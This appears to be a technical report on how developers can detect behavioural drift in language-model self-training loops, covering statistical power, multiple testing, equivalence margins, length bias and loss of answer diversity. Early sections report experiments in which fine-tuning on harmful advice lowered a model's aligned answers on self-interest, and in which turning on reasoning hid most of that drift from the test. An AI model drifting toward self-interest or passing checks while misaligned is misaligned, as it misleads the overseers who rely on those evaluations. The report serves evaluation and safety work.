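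As a second check, Kaplan caused drift on purpose by fine-tuning two open models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share that were subtly harmful. Because any fine-tuning can change behaviour, Kaplan mainly compared the results with a model trained only on correct advice. Similarly, someone running a self-training loop could train a second copy of the model on randomly chosen answers, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of training.

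The drift in these experiments came from harmful medical and financial advice, not from self-training. The experiments show how well the instrument works and two ways a test can miss drift, but they don't show whether self-training would change these traits.

Averaging across traits can hide drift in one of them. In a preliminary run that covered seven traits, the overall share of aligned replies fell by 2.6 points after training on harmful advice, which was within the noise, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

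The other is to test a reasoning model only with its reasoning on. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often it gave the aligned answer on self-interest than the same model trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
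| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model scored 75% and would have passed the test. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. One explanation Kaplan considers is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so training mainly changed how the model answers without it. Many self-training loops for maths do train on written reasoning, and the pattern could differ there, so it makes sense to test with reasoning both on and off.

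Readings of the same unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers. The frozen control should therefore run on the same server as the trained model and at about the same time, which makes it a better baseline than an old score for the round-zero model.

### Measuring again after choosing

Kaplan first measured an 18-point drop in self-interest, then a 12-point drop with new stems. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers choose a trait to retest because it changed a lot, since part of the first change was probably luck.

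The same thing happens when a developer keeps whichever version scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores higher. With 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops changed instructions, not weights, but picking a checkpoint or a seed by its score creates the same statistical problem. The chosen version needs a second test on questions that weren't used to choose it.

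### How many probes are enough

The number of probes depends mostly on the size of the change the developer wants to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction. If the trait's rate goes from p₁ to p₂, and the two models answer separate sets of independent probes, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

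probes. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the 5% and the 80%.

| Change in the trait's rate | Probes per model |
|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| 20% to 23.2% | about 2,600 |
| 20% to 30.7% | about 260 |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | about 4,000 |

The two rows that start at 20% show the earlier example of opening praise, with a win rate of 60%, after one round and after three. The total change is a little over three times as large as the first step. Because the number of probes needed to detect a change falls with the square of its size, detecting the total change takes only a tenth as many. A developer with 300 probes would probably catch this drift by comparing round three with round zero, but would probably miss it every time by comparing each round only with the one before.

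Comparing each round with the previous one is still useful for detecting sudden changes. In one of Xu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, test accuracy started at 17.6%, rose to 20.8%, fell to 6.4% and then rose again to 19.2%. Comparing only the first and last figures would suggest a small improvement, even though the model was no longer finishing most of its answers.

These sample sizes assume independent probes. If similarity between paraphrases triples the variance, the required 430 replies rise to about 1,300. Asking the same few questions more often gives a better estimate of how the model answers those questions, but not of how it would answer others. A test with very few prompts can easily produce a false result, as happened with a ten-prompt refusal test in *Phantom Gains*.

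### Asking both models the same questions

A developer can often manage with fewer probes by giving both models the same ones and comparing the replies probe by probe. If a question is hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out. For a trait that each reply either shows or doesn't show, the required number becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

where Δ is the change in the rate and d is the share of probes on which the two models differ. Take the fall from 95% to 90% again. If the models' replies were unrelated, they would differ on 14% of probes, and the answer would still be about 430. If 8% of probes got worse and 3% got better, it would be about 340. If 5% got worse and none got better, 150 would be enough.

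The standard test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the probes that changed. Suppose that out of 400 probes, 32 got worse and 12 got better. If training had made no difference, each of these 44 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time.

Pairing works best when the developer also averages several replies to each probe. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of test questions from noise in a model's answers. Pairing mostly reduces the first kind and averaging the second. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable with one answer per problem and no pairing. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. The benefit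 can be even greater for closely related models. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang estimated that the noise from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the noise in the answers, most of which averaging can remove. Successive rounds of self-training are related in the same way.

### Testing many traits over many rounds

A developer who tests five traits after each of five rounds makes 25 comparisons. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

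The tests are not independent, because they all compare a later round with the same round-zero measurement. If the developer measures round zero only once and happens to get an unusually low flattery rate, flattery will seem to have risen in all five later rounds. Averaging several evaluations of the round-zero model makes this less likely.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value below 0.002. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if nothing had changed.) This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it misses many real changes. False-discovery control is less strict, and is meant to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the changes the developer flags. In the usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest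 and compares each in turn with its own limit, which is 0.002 for the first, 0.004 for the second, and so on up to 0.05 for the 25th. The developer then finds the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and flags that result and all those before it.

Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the developer would flag all four. With the Bonferroni correction, they would flag only the first, and with false-discovery-rate control, they would flag the first three.

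Xu and colleagues replaced the faulty statistic for new abilities with a test that controls false discoveries. They pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers to each AIME problem, and tested whether the trained model did better on each problem. As a check, they held out each of the eleven evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. Across the resulting 660 tests, an uncorrected 5% threshold produced 13 false detections and the corrected procedure produced none.

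The untrained model had solved 22 of the problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. By this test, the self-training runs improved on at most two of these, while training on a larger model's solutions improved on 8 to 11. Most of the detectable gains from self-training were on problems that the untrained model had already solved more than five times.

The choice of correction depends partly on what a false alarm costs, and monitoring over many rounds needs alarm rules of its own.

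### Showing that a trait stayed the same

A test may find no significant change only because its sample was too small. To show that a trait has stayed about the same, the developer needs an equivalence margin, the largest acceptable change. If the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin, the developer can rule out a larger change in either direction. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because this check is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

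Kaplan used a margin of 5 points either way. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice had an interval from −2.9 to +0.9 points on self-interest, so its answers stayed within the margin. With reasoning off, the model trained on 25% harmful advice had an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. Neither result was statistically significant, but the second is compatible with a 9-point drop, so it would be wrong to call it "no change".

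Showing that a rate has stayed within a chosen margin can take a lot of data. If a model flatters users in 20% of its replies and the true rate hasn't changed, the models before and after training each need about 1,100 independent, unpaired probes for an 80% chance of showing that the rate stayed within 5 percentage points. The margin should also suit the trait. A rise in flattery from 20% to 24% might be tolerable, but a model that goes from helping with 1% of dangerous requests to 5% has also changed by 4 points, and it is now five times as likely to help. It is best to choose the margin before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one wide enough to contain the confidence interval.

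## Response length

Length is a good trait to measure first because it takes almost no work. The software that runs a model already counts the tokens in each reply, so a developer needs no judge or answer key and can measure length in the replies collected for all the other probes.

Length also distorts other measurements. Longer answers repeat more words, which lowers some diversity scores. Some confidence measures multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers score lower even when the probability per token is the same. At 0.95 per token, the product is about 0.6% for 100 tokens and 0.0035% for 200. Length may also affect the scores a judge model gives replies for quality or flattery.

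### How answers get longer

Suppose a model writes four answers to each prompt. The answers average 1,000 characters with a standard deviation of 300, and the judge's scores correlate with length at 0.3. If lengths and scores are roughly normally distributed, the top-scoring answers will average about 1,090 characters and the lowest-scoring about 910. The top-scoring answers become the preferred examples and the lowest-scoring become the rejected ones.

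If training matches the model to the preferred examples, its responses average 1,090 characters at the start of the next round. If the judge and the relative spread of lengths stay the same, the average reaches about 1,300 characters after three rounds and 2,400 after ten, even though length accounts for only 9% of the variance in the judge's scores.

Answers grew faster than this in the 2024 experiment on self-rewarding models. Yuan and colleagues tested each model on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests. The average answer length was 1,092 for the round-zero model (iteration 1 in the paper), 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. These lengths are probably in characters, the usual unit for this test. Over the same rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers acknowledged that length might explain part of the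 improvement, but they did not separate its effect from other causes.

DPO can also push length far beyond the examples it trains on. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. The preferred answers were 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average. In one run, length almost doubled within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate also peaked at that point, and further training only made the answers longer. These were single rounds of training on human preferences, but in a self-training loop the overlong answers would be the candidates for the next round.

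### Length bias in current reward models

Some loops score answers with a reward model, a separate network trained to output a single number for quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for length bias. For each grade-school maths question, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias should score each correct version above the wrong answer equally often.

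All five reward models were biased by length, but in different directions. The oldest often picked the correct answer when it was long, but was close to chance when the correct answer was short. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A developer therefore can't assume that training with a current reward model will make answers longer.

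A simple correlation between length and reward can miss this. For one of the newer models, the correlation across a broad benchmark was 0.27, even though the model penalised wordiness when correctness was held fixed. Long answers in a mixed benchmark may be better, or may belong to prompts that get higher scores.

To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise correct answers, and removed the direction in which the two differed. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to maths questions. The average size of the correlation between length and reward within a question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the bias had reduced accuracy only slightly in that setting.

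The same reward models also gave lower scores to expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Selecting responses with such a model could therefore remove hedging even if it had no effect on length.

### How answers get shorter

Self-distillation can shorten answers even without a judge. The teacher is the same model with a solution in its prompt, so it needs less reasoning and is less uncertain.

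In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured response length on 100 maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model usually got wrong. They varied the prompt's contents and counted the model's uses of ten words that often signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
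|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that the style changed as well as the length. With the full solution, the model used a third as many uncertainty words per token.

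The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct answers it had written without help and on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view. The first set averaged about 12,000 tokens per answer and the second about 2,000. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 54.8%. Training on the long answers reduced its score to 51.0%, and training on the short ones reduced it to 20.2%. On MATH-500, a broader set, the original, long-answer and short-answer models scored 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively. Both training sets contained only correct answers, so a filter for correctness would have passed either one.

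Self-distillation on the model's own attempts had a similar effect. With about 14,000 varied training problems and the full solution in the teacher's prompt, performance on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solution reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped a little, and a lower learning rate only delayed the decline.

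Kim and colleagues tested whether losing the uncertainty words causes the damage by penalising all ten during GRPO, even in correct answers. Performance fell, though less than under self-distillation. This suggests that the words matter, but the penalty also shortened the answers, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from that of writing out less reasoning.

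When self-training shortens a model's answers, accuracy can rise, fall or barely change. On a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question, self-distillation shortened answers and improved accuracy on held-out questions of the same types. In maths runs with 128 or fewer training problems, it made answers up to eight times shorter and quickly raised the training score, but accuracy on unfamiliar competition problems fell, most of all with the smallest training sets. GRPO shortened the answers of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode with little change in competition scores. When answers get shorter, the developer therefore needs to test the model on problems unlike those in the training set.

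Most of these runs kept the teacher fixed at the round-zero model. When the teacher's weights instead moved slowly toward the student's, answers shortened more sharply and performance fell further, probably because each more confident student made the next teacher more confident.

### Answers that hit the token limit

Evaluations usually stop a reply after a fixed number of tokens. A maths answer cut off before its final result counts as wrong, so longer replies can look like a loss of ability.

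A 2,048-token limit distorted one comparison in a study by Xu and colleagues. Alongside two self-trained models, they tested a model trained on solutions from a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. It picked up the larger model's wordy style, and the share of its answers cut off by the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. By their count, it stopped solving 177 problems and started solving 161 others, which made its training method look like the most destructive in the study. But among the answers that finished, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, compared with a rise from 65.5% to 70.2% for self-training on answers checked against a key. The two self-trained models had stable cut-off rates of 12% to 17%, so the limit did not distort their results in the same way.

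Accuracy among finished answers is also biased, because answers to easy problems need fewer tokens and are more likely to finish. A separate test still supports the conclusion that the method worked. On AIME problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, training on the larger model's solutions raised accuracy from about 18% to between 31% and 34%, even though the limit cut off more than a third of the answers.

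When a token limit cuts off many answers, a developer can at least report a range for the score. If 80% of answers finish and three-quarters of those are correct, the score is 60%, but with unlimited tokens it could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Rerunning the unfinished answers with a higher limit narrows the range. The round-zero model needs the same higher limit, or the comparison will favour the trained one.

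### What to measure

For every reply, the developer should record the number of tokens, the type of task, whether the model stopped by itself or hit the token limit, and, if there is an answer key, whether the answer was correct. For models that write out their reasoning, it helps to count tokens in the reasoning and the final reply separately, since one can shrink while the other grows.

1. **Median length for each type of task.** A single overall figure can stay level while maths solutions shrink and advice gets longer.
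2. **The 95th percentile for each type of task.** Suppose 90 of 100 answers have 400 tokens and the other ten repeat themselves until they reach a limit of 8,192. The median is still 400, the mean is about 1,180, and the 95th percentile is 8,192. Once more than 5% of answers hit the limit, this percentile cannot rise any further, so it has to be read alongside the next figure.
3. **The share of answers cut off.** This belongs beside every accuracy score, for the trained model and the frozen control alike.
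4. **Length at equal correctness.** For each question that both models answered correctly at least once, compare the median lengths of their correct answers, then average the differences across questions.

Comparing response lengths on the same questions prevents a change in accuracy from being mistaken for a change in style. Suppose a model uses 300 tokens to solve an easy problem and 1,200 to solve a hard one. If training raises the share of hard problems among its correct answers from 10% to 30%, the average length of those answers rises from 390 to 570 tokens, even though no individual solution has become longer.

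A developer can also run Fein and colleagues' test on the loop's own judge, using short and long versions of correct answers. If the model grades itself, the developer needs to repeat the test each round. If the loop uses self-distillation, counting uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens takes little extra effort. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the nearest substitute is a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts the judge's verdicts for the difference in length between the two answers.

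### Length-regularised training and its costs

If selection favours long answers, a developer can correct the scores for length before choosing the training pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this in a loop with no separate judge. The loop scored each answer by how much more probable DPO had made it, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Park and colleagues had found that length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in such scores on a model's own answers, but little of the variance on its training data.

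In the first round, the preferred answers averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a per-character penalty from every score and searched for the penalty that brought the average gap closest to zero. With a penalty of 0.023 per character, the gap was −21 characters. The search only re-ranks existing answers, so it requires no extra training runs. The gap still needs checking for each type of task, because opposite gaps can cancel in the average.

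The other option is to change the training loss. In the notation of the DPO formula given earlier, Park and colleagues minimise

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] + α( |w| − |l| ) )

The new terms are |w| and |l|, the lengths of the answers in tokens, and α, the strength of the correction. As before, w is the preferred answer, l the rejected one, π the model in training, π₀ the frozen reference copy, and σ the logistic function. β controls how close the model stays to the reference. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO.

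The formula comes from subtracting α|y| from the reward r(y) that the model is supposed to maximise. The best model under that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − α|y|)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + α|y| + a constant

and the constant cancels when the loss compares two answers to the same prompt.

The α term penalizes length even though it has a plus sign. When the preferred answer is longer, the term is positive, which lowers the loss and gives the pair less influence on the model. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α at 0.01, the weight is 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The weight never reaches zero, so answers can still get longer if nearly all the preferred ones are longer.

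A length penalty can hold length steady over several rounds. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds. A separate reward model chose between its answers in the second and third. Average length on AlpacaEval reached about 5,600 by the third round without the penalty, but stayed close to 2,000 when they applied it from the second round on.

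The penalty reduced the raw win rate against a GPT-4 model from 57.6% to 50.3%, but raised the length-controlled win rate from 45.5% to 50.5%. A team that tracks only raw wins would conclude that the penalty had made the model worse. Accuracy on grade-school maths also fell, from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Liu and colleagues give no maths score for the model trained without the penalty, so the repeated training, not the penalty, could have caused the fall. They also note that length is not the same as verbosity. The penalty does not distinguish a necessary step in a proof from a repeated sentence, so a developer who uses it should also check accuracy on problems that need long solutions.

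## Diversity of answers

A model's answers can become more alike while their length and accuracy stay the same. Suppose we ask a model sixteen times how many handshakes take place if ten people each shake hands once with everyone else. The answers can differ in wording. They can also differ in strategy, with some multiplying 10 by 9 and halving the result, and others adding 9 + 8 + 7 and so on down to 1. Coverage is the share of problems in a set for which at least one sampled answer is right. Training can change variety in wording, variety in strategy, or coverage without changing the other two, so each needs its own measure.

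### Measuring coverage and strategy

The usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled answers. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Take a test of two problems, each of which a model solves half the time before training:

| | Solve rate, problem A | Solve rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| After | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

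Suppose a model solves each of two problems, A and B, half the time. After self-training, it always solves A but solves B only 10% of the time. Average accuracy has risen from 50% to 55%, but coverage, the average chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, has fallen from 94% to 67%. This is because four attempts at B now all fail 66% of the time (0.9⁴), up from 6% (0.5⁴). The drop affects later training even if users only ever see one answer. If each round samples four candidates per problem and keeps the correct ones, B will usually contribute nothing to the training set, so further rounds have little chance of repairing the loss.

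Counting strategies can miss a loss of diversity. Suppose a model uses four strategies in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training changes the shares to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The count is still four, but the effective number of strategies, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, falls from 3.3 to 1.9. The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two randomly chosen answers use the same strategy, which rises from 30% to 52%. An effective number of 1.9 means that two answers share a strategy about as often as they would if the model chose evenly between two strategies.

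### Why self-distillation favours common answers

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a version of self-distillation in which the demonstration, the solution in the teacher's prompt, is picked at random from the model's own correct answers.

An answer picked at random will usually be of a common kind. After reading it, the teacher gives a higher probability to similar text. A student answer that takes the common route therefore gets strong support, while an equally correct answer that takes a rare route gets little or none.

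Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, and π₀(y|d) for its probability when demonstration d is in the prompt. If β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy under self-distillation is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( E[ log( π₀(y|d) / π₀(y) ) ] / (1+β) )

where E is the average over demonstrations. The log ratio measures how much a demonstration raises the probability of y. The corresponding policy for reinforcement learning with reward r is

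π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Two correct answers earn the same reward, so the second formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps their ratio. The first formula can shift the ratio further toward the more common answer. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 80% of the time and by geometry 20%, always correctly. The teacher uses algebra 95% of the time when shown an algebraic solution, and geometry 60% of the time when shown a geometric one. If 80% of demonstrations are algebraic, the average log ratio is about 0 for algebra and −0.89 for geometry. With β = 0, the ratio of algebra to geometry grows from 4 to 9.7, and algebra's share rises to 91%. With a penalty of β = 1, algebra's share still rises to 86%.

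The formula predicts narrowing only if demonstrations support the common answer more than the rare one on average. It also assumes a fixed teacher and demonstrations from the starting model, but in most of the paper's experiments both changed during training. These changes probably increase the narrowing, since common answers supply more of the later demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less diverse. Its ideal policy preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers, but actual training uses small samples and stops before reaching that policy.

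### Graph paths and science questions

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the prediction on a puzzle in which strategies are easy to count. Several chains of nodes lead out from a starting point. For example, one might pass only through birds and another only through fruits. Two of the chains end at the target, and either is a correct route. In the training graphs, some correct routes had 11 nodes and others had 15, so a model could do well by always taking the short one.

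The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,000 such graphs, with three seeds per method. Self-distillation gave good accuracy on new graphs of the same kind and the best pass@1 on larger ones, but extra attempts solved few more graphs. In a harder test, they cut a link on the way to one of the two targets, which left fewer valid routes. The self-distilled models solved none of these graphs. They also visited the fewest kinds of chain across 64 answers to each question.

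The researchers replaced the teacher's demonstrations with correct solutions from other models, using sets of increasing diversity. The diversity of the students' answers stayed low with every set.

The second experiment used multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table gives percentages averaged over the four subjects and three seeds.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, pass@1 | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, pass@16 |
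|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 75.3 |

Each row describes separately trained models, and the table has no scores from before training. It shows that self-distillation ended with lower coverage than GRPO, but not whether coverage fell relative to the round-zero model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, wrongly describes self-distillation as lowering Qwen3-8B's pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%, but 83.6% is the score of the model trained with GRPO.

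The pattern also had exceptions. In materials science, the self-distilled Olmo models beat GRPO on both measures. Pass@16 is also a lenient test for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options would score 99%, so some of GRPO's advantage may come from answering less consistently. This is less of a concern for the graph puzzle, because a correct answer has to trace a whole route.

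### Why token entropy pointed the wrong way

Many training runs already log token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, but it is an unreliable measure of diversity. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16. On the graphs, they had lower entropy and lower diversity, as expected. But ordinary GRPO and a version with a diversity reward had similar entropy there, although the latter explored clearly more kinds of chain.

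A likely reason is that token entropy treats uncertainty about wording the same as uncertainty about strategy. Suppose an answer contains 100 places where the model chooses evenly between two synonyms, and one place where it chooses evenly among four strategies. The synonyms contribute 100 bits of entropy and the strategy contributes 2. If training removed the choice of strategy, the total would fall by only about 2%, and slightly more varied wording could offset that drop.

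### Changes in wording over many rounds

Two long experiments without selection show a similar problem with measures of wording. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) followed five models of 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters through eleven generations, counting the original. Each generation produced 3,000 texts, and the next was trained on all of them.

In the smallest model, GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more frequent, and hedges such as "perhaps" became 44% more frequent. Question marks fell by 92%, passive sentences by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. But a developer who tracked only the usual summary scores would have concluded that the prose was getting richer, because sentence parse trees became 45% deeper on average and the average share of distinct words in a 100-word stretch rose from 89% to 98%.

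Liu proposes that constructions disappear faster the more nested grammatical relations they need. Across 17 features and five models, nesting depth had a correlation of 0.54 with the rate of decline, compared with 0.04 when a model was trained on human text instead. In GPT-2 alone the correlation was 0.37, which could be chance. The tendency also has many exceptions. Exclamation marks, among the simplest features, fell by 99%, and question marks became more common in one of the larger models. These results are a reason to count particular constructions as well as track averages.

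Self-training can reduce the number of different words a model uses while making their frequencies more even. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) trained GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations, sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. The number of different words in the first 13,000 words of output fell by 24% as rare words disappeared. However, collision entropy, the base-2 logarithm of the effective number of words, rose by 0.91 bits, so the effective number nearly doubled. It rose because the most common function words became less dominant, with "the" falling from 4.9% to 1.8% of all words.

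If four options have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and then become three options with a third each, the count falls from 4 to 3 while the effective number rises from 1.9 to 3. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the count gives full weight to rare options, while the effective number depends mostly on common ones.

Other standard scores barely reflected the change. Distinct-n, the share of n-word sequences that are unique, and self-BLEU, which measures how much texts overlap, changed by less than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 for sequences of two words or more. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on a held-out novel, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose by a factor of 3.8. Results also depended on text length. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the last generation used more different words than the first. Srivastava recommends reporting several entropy measures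 at a stated text length, along with a separate measure of quality.

Sampler settings can also raise measured word diversity. One model in the study had a default repetition penalty, which makes words the model has already used less likely. Over nine generations of training on top-p samples, its effective number of words rose with the penalty and fell without it. Liu's loops used a penalty of the same strength, which may have raised the 100-word score, though Srivastava saw a similar rise in GPT-2 without one.

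A setting as simple as the random seed can cause a rapid loss of diversity. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced repeated phrases to the seed in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a developer sets one seed for a batch, every request in the batch gets the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeats those draws in every generation. The draws happen to favour certain phrases, training makes those phrases more probable, and the same draws then favour them again. In one 1.6-billion-parameter model, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. With a different seed for each request, it stayed above 0.99. The repetition also persists in the weights. When the researchers gave the affected model separate seeds, one phrase still opened 46% of its texts. The rapid loss did not occur at a temperature of 0.7. In other models, text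 decayed into strings of symbols or unrelated words but still scored as highly diverse, because no two samples were the same.

Selection can reduce the variety of answers in later rounds without lowering performance on the target. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) ran a preference-trained loop for four rounds and counted the distinct completions in 100 samples. In one variant, the counts were 64, 82, 39 and 5, while accuracy rose from 34.3% to 36.5%. Anyone checking after two rounds would have seen diversity increasing.

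### A warning from 2024

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) compared repeated supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, repeated DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and alternating between the two. All three methods began with fine-tuning on supplied solutions. The diversity tests used Mistral-7B, with 50 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.75. Under all three methods, both correct and incorrect answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used.

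In the same study, the earlier model was given up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had missed and the trained model had solved, and it solved nearly all of them. Training had mostly made the model better at producing answers it could already reach. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that most detectable gains from self-training were on problems the untrained model sometimes solved.

After training on grade-school maths, the models took an unfamiliar algebra test from a harder set. Accuracy fell with repeated fine-tuning and with the alternating method, but rose with repeated DPO. Wu and colleagues found that DPO widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems, and concluded that its gains came at the expense of the hard ones. The wider gap cannot establish that, because they measured it relative to accuracy on the easy problems, so it can grow even when accuracy on both improves.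 For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on easy problems and from 10% to 12% on hard ones, the measure rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

The models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024, and many current loops use reinforcement learning or self-distillation instead. The results are a good reason to measure diversity, but they don't predict how much diversity a current loop will lose.

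### Changing the divergence or the teacher

Some loss of entropy comes from training on the same answers repeatedly or from top-p sampling, and can be avoided by making a single pass over exact samples. Sumit and colleagues found that entropy stayed flat for five rounds when they did this. Self-distillation needs other remedies, because the teacher's prompt itself reduces uncertainty.

One is to change how training measures the distance between student and teacher. If t is the teacher's probability for a token and s the student's, the two standard choices are

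forward KL = Σ t · log(t/s)

reverse KL = Σ s · log(s/t)

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 50% each and the student gives them 99% and 1%. The forward KL divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for giving little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalizes a student less for concentrating on one of the likely tokens. If the student can match the teacher exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same point, so the choice between them matters only while the student is still far from the teacher.

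Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, tested this on Olmo 3 7B with chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL but stayed stable under a mixture of the two divergences. Entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest version of the student, because any certainty the student gained passed into the next teacher. A slow-moving teacher prevented this, even when its weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each update. As long as entropy did not collapse, the choice of divergence and teacher changed accuracy by only a few points.

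The study ran only one seed per curve, and it measured token entropy but not pass@k or the variety of strategies. Nicolicioiu and colleagues' models also learned from slow-moving teachers, and on the science questions they kept more token entropy than the GRPO models but covered fewer questions. A slow teacher and a suitable divergence are therefore sensible protection against collapse, but they are not known to preserve different ways of solving a problem.

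### Rewarding rare solutions

A developer can also reward variety directly. In the graph puzzle, Nicolicioiu and colleagues added a bonus to each answer's reward in GRPO. The bonus equaled the share of other answers in the group that shared no kind of node with that answer. It led the model to explore many more kinds of chain and improved results on the graphs with a missing link.

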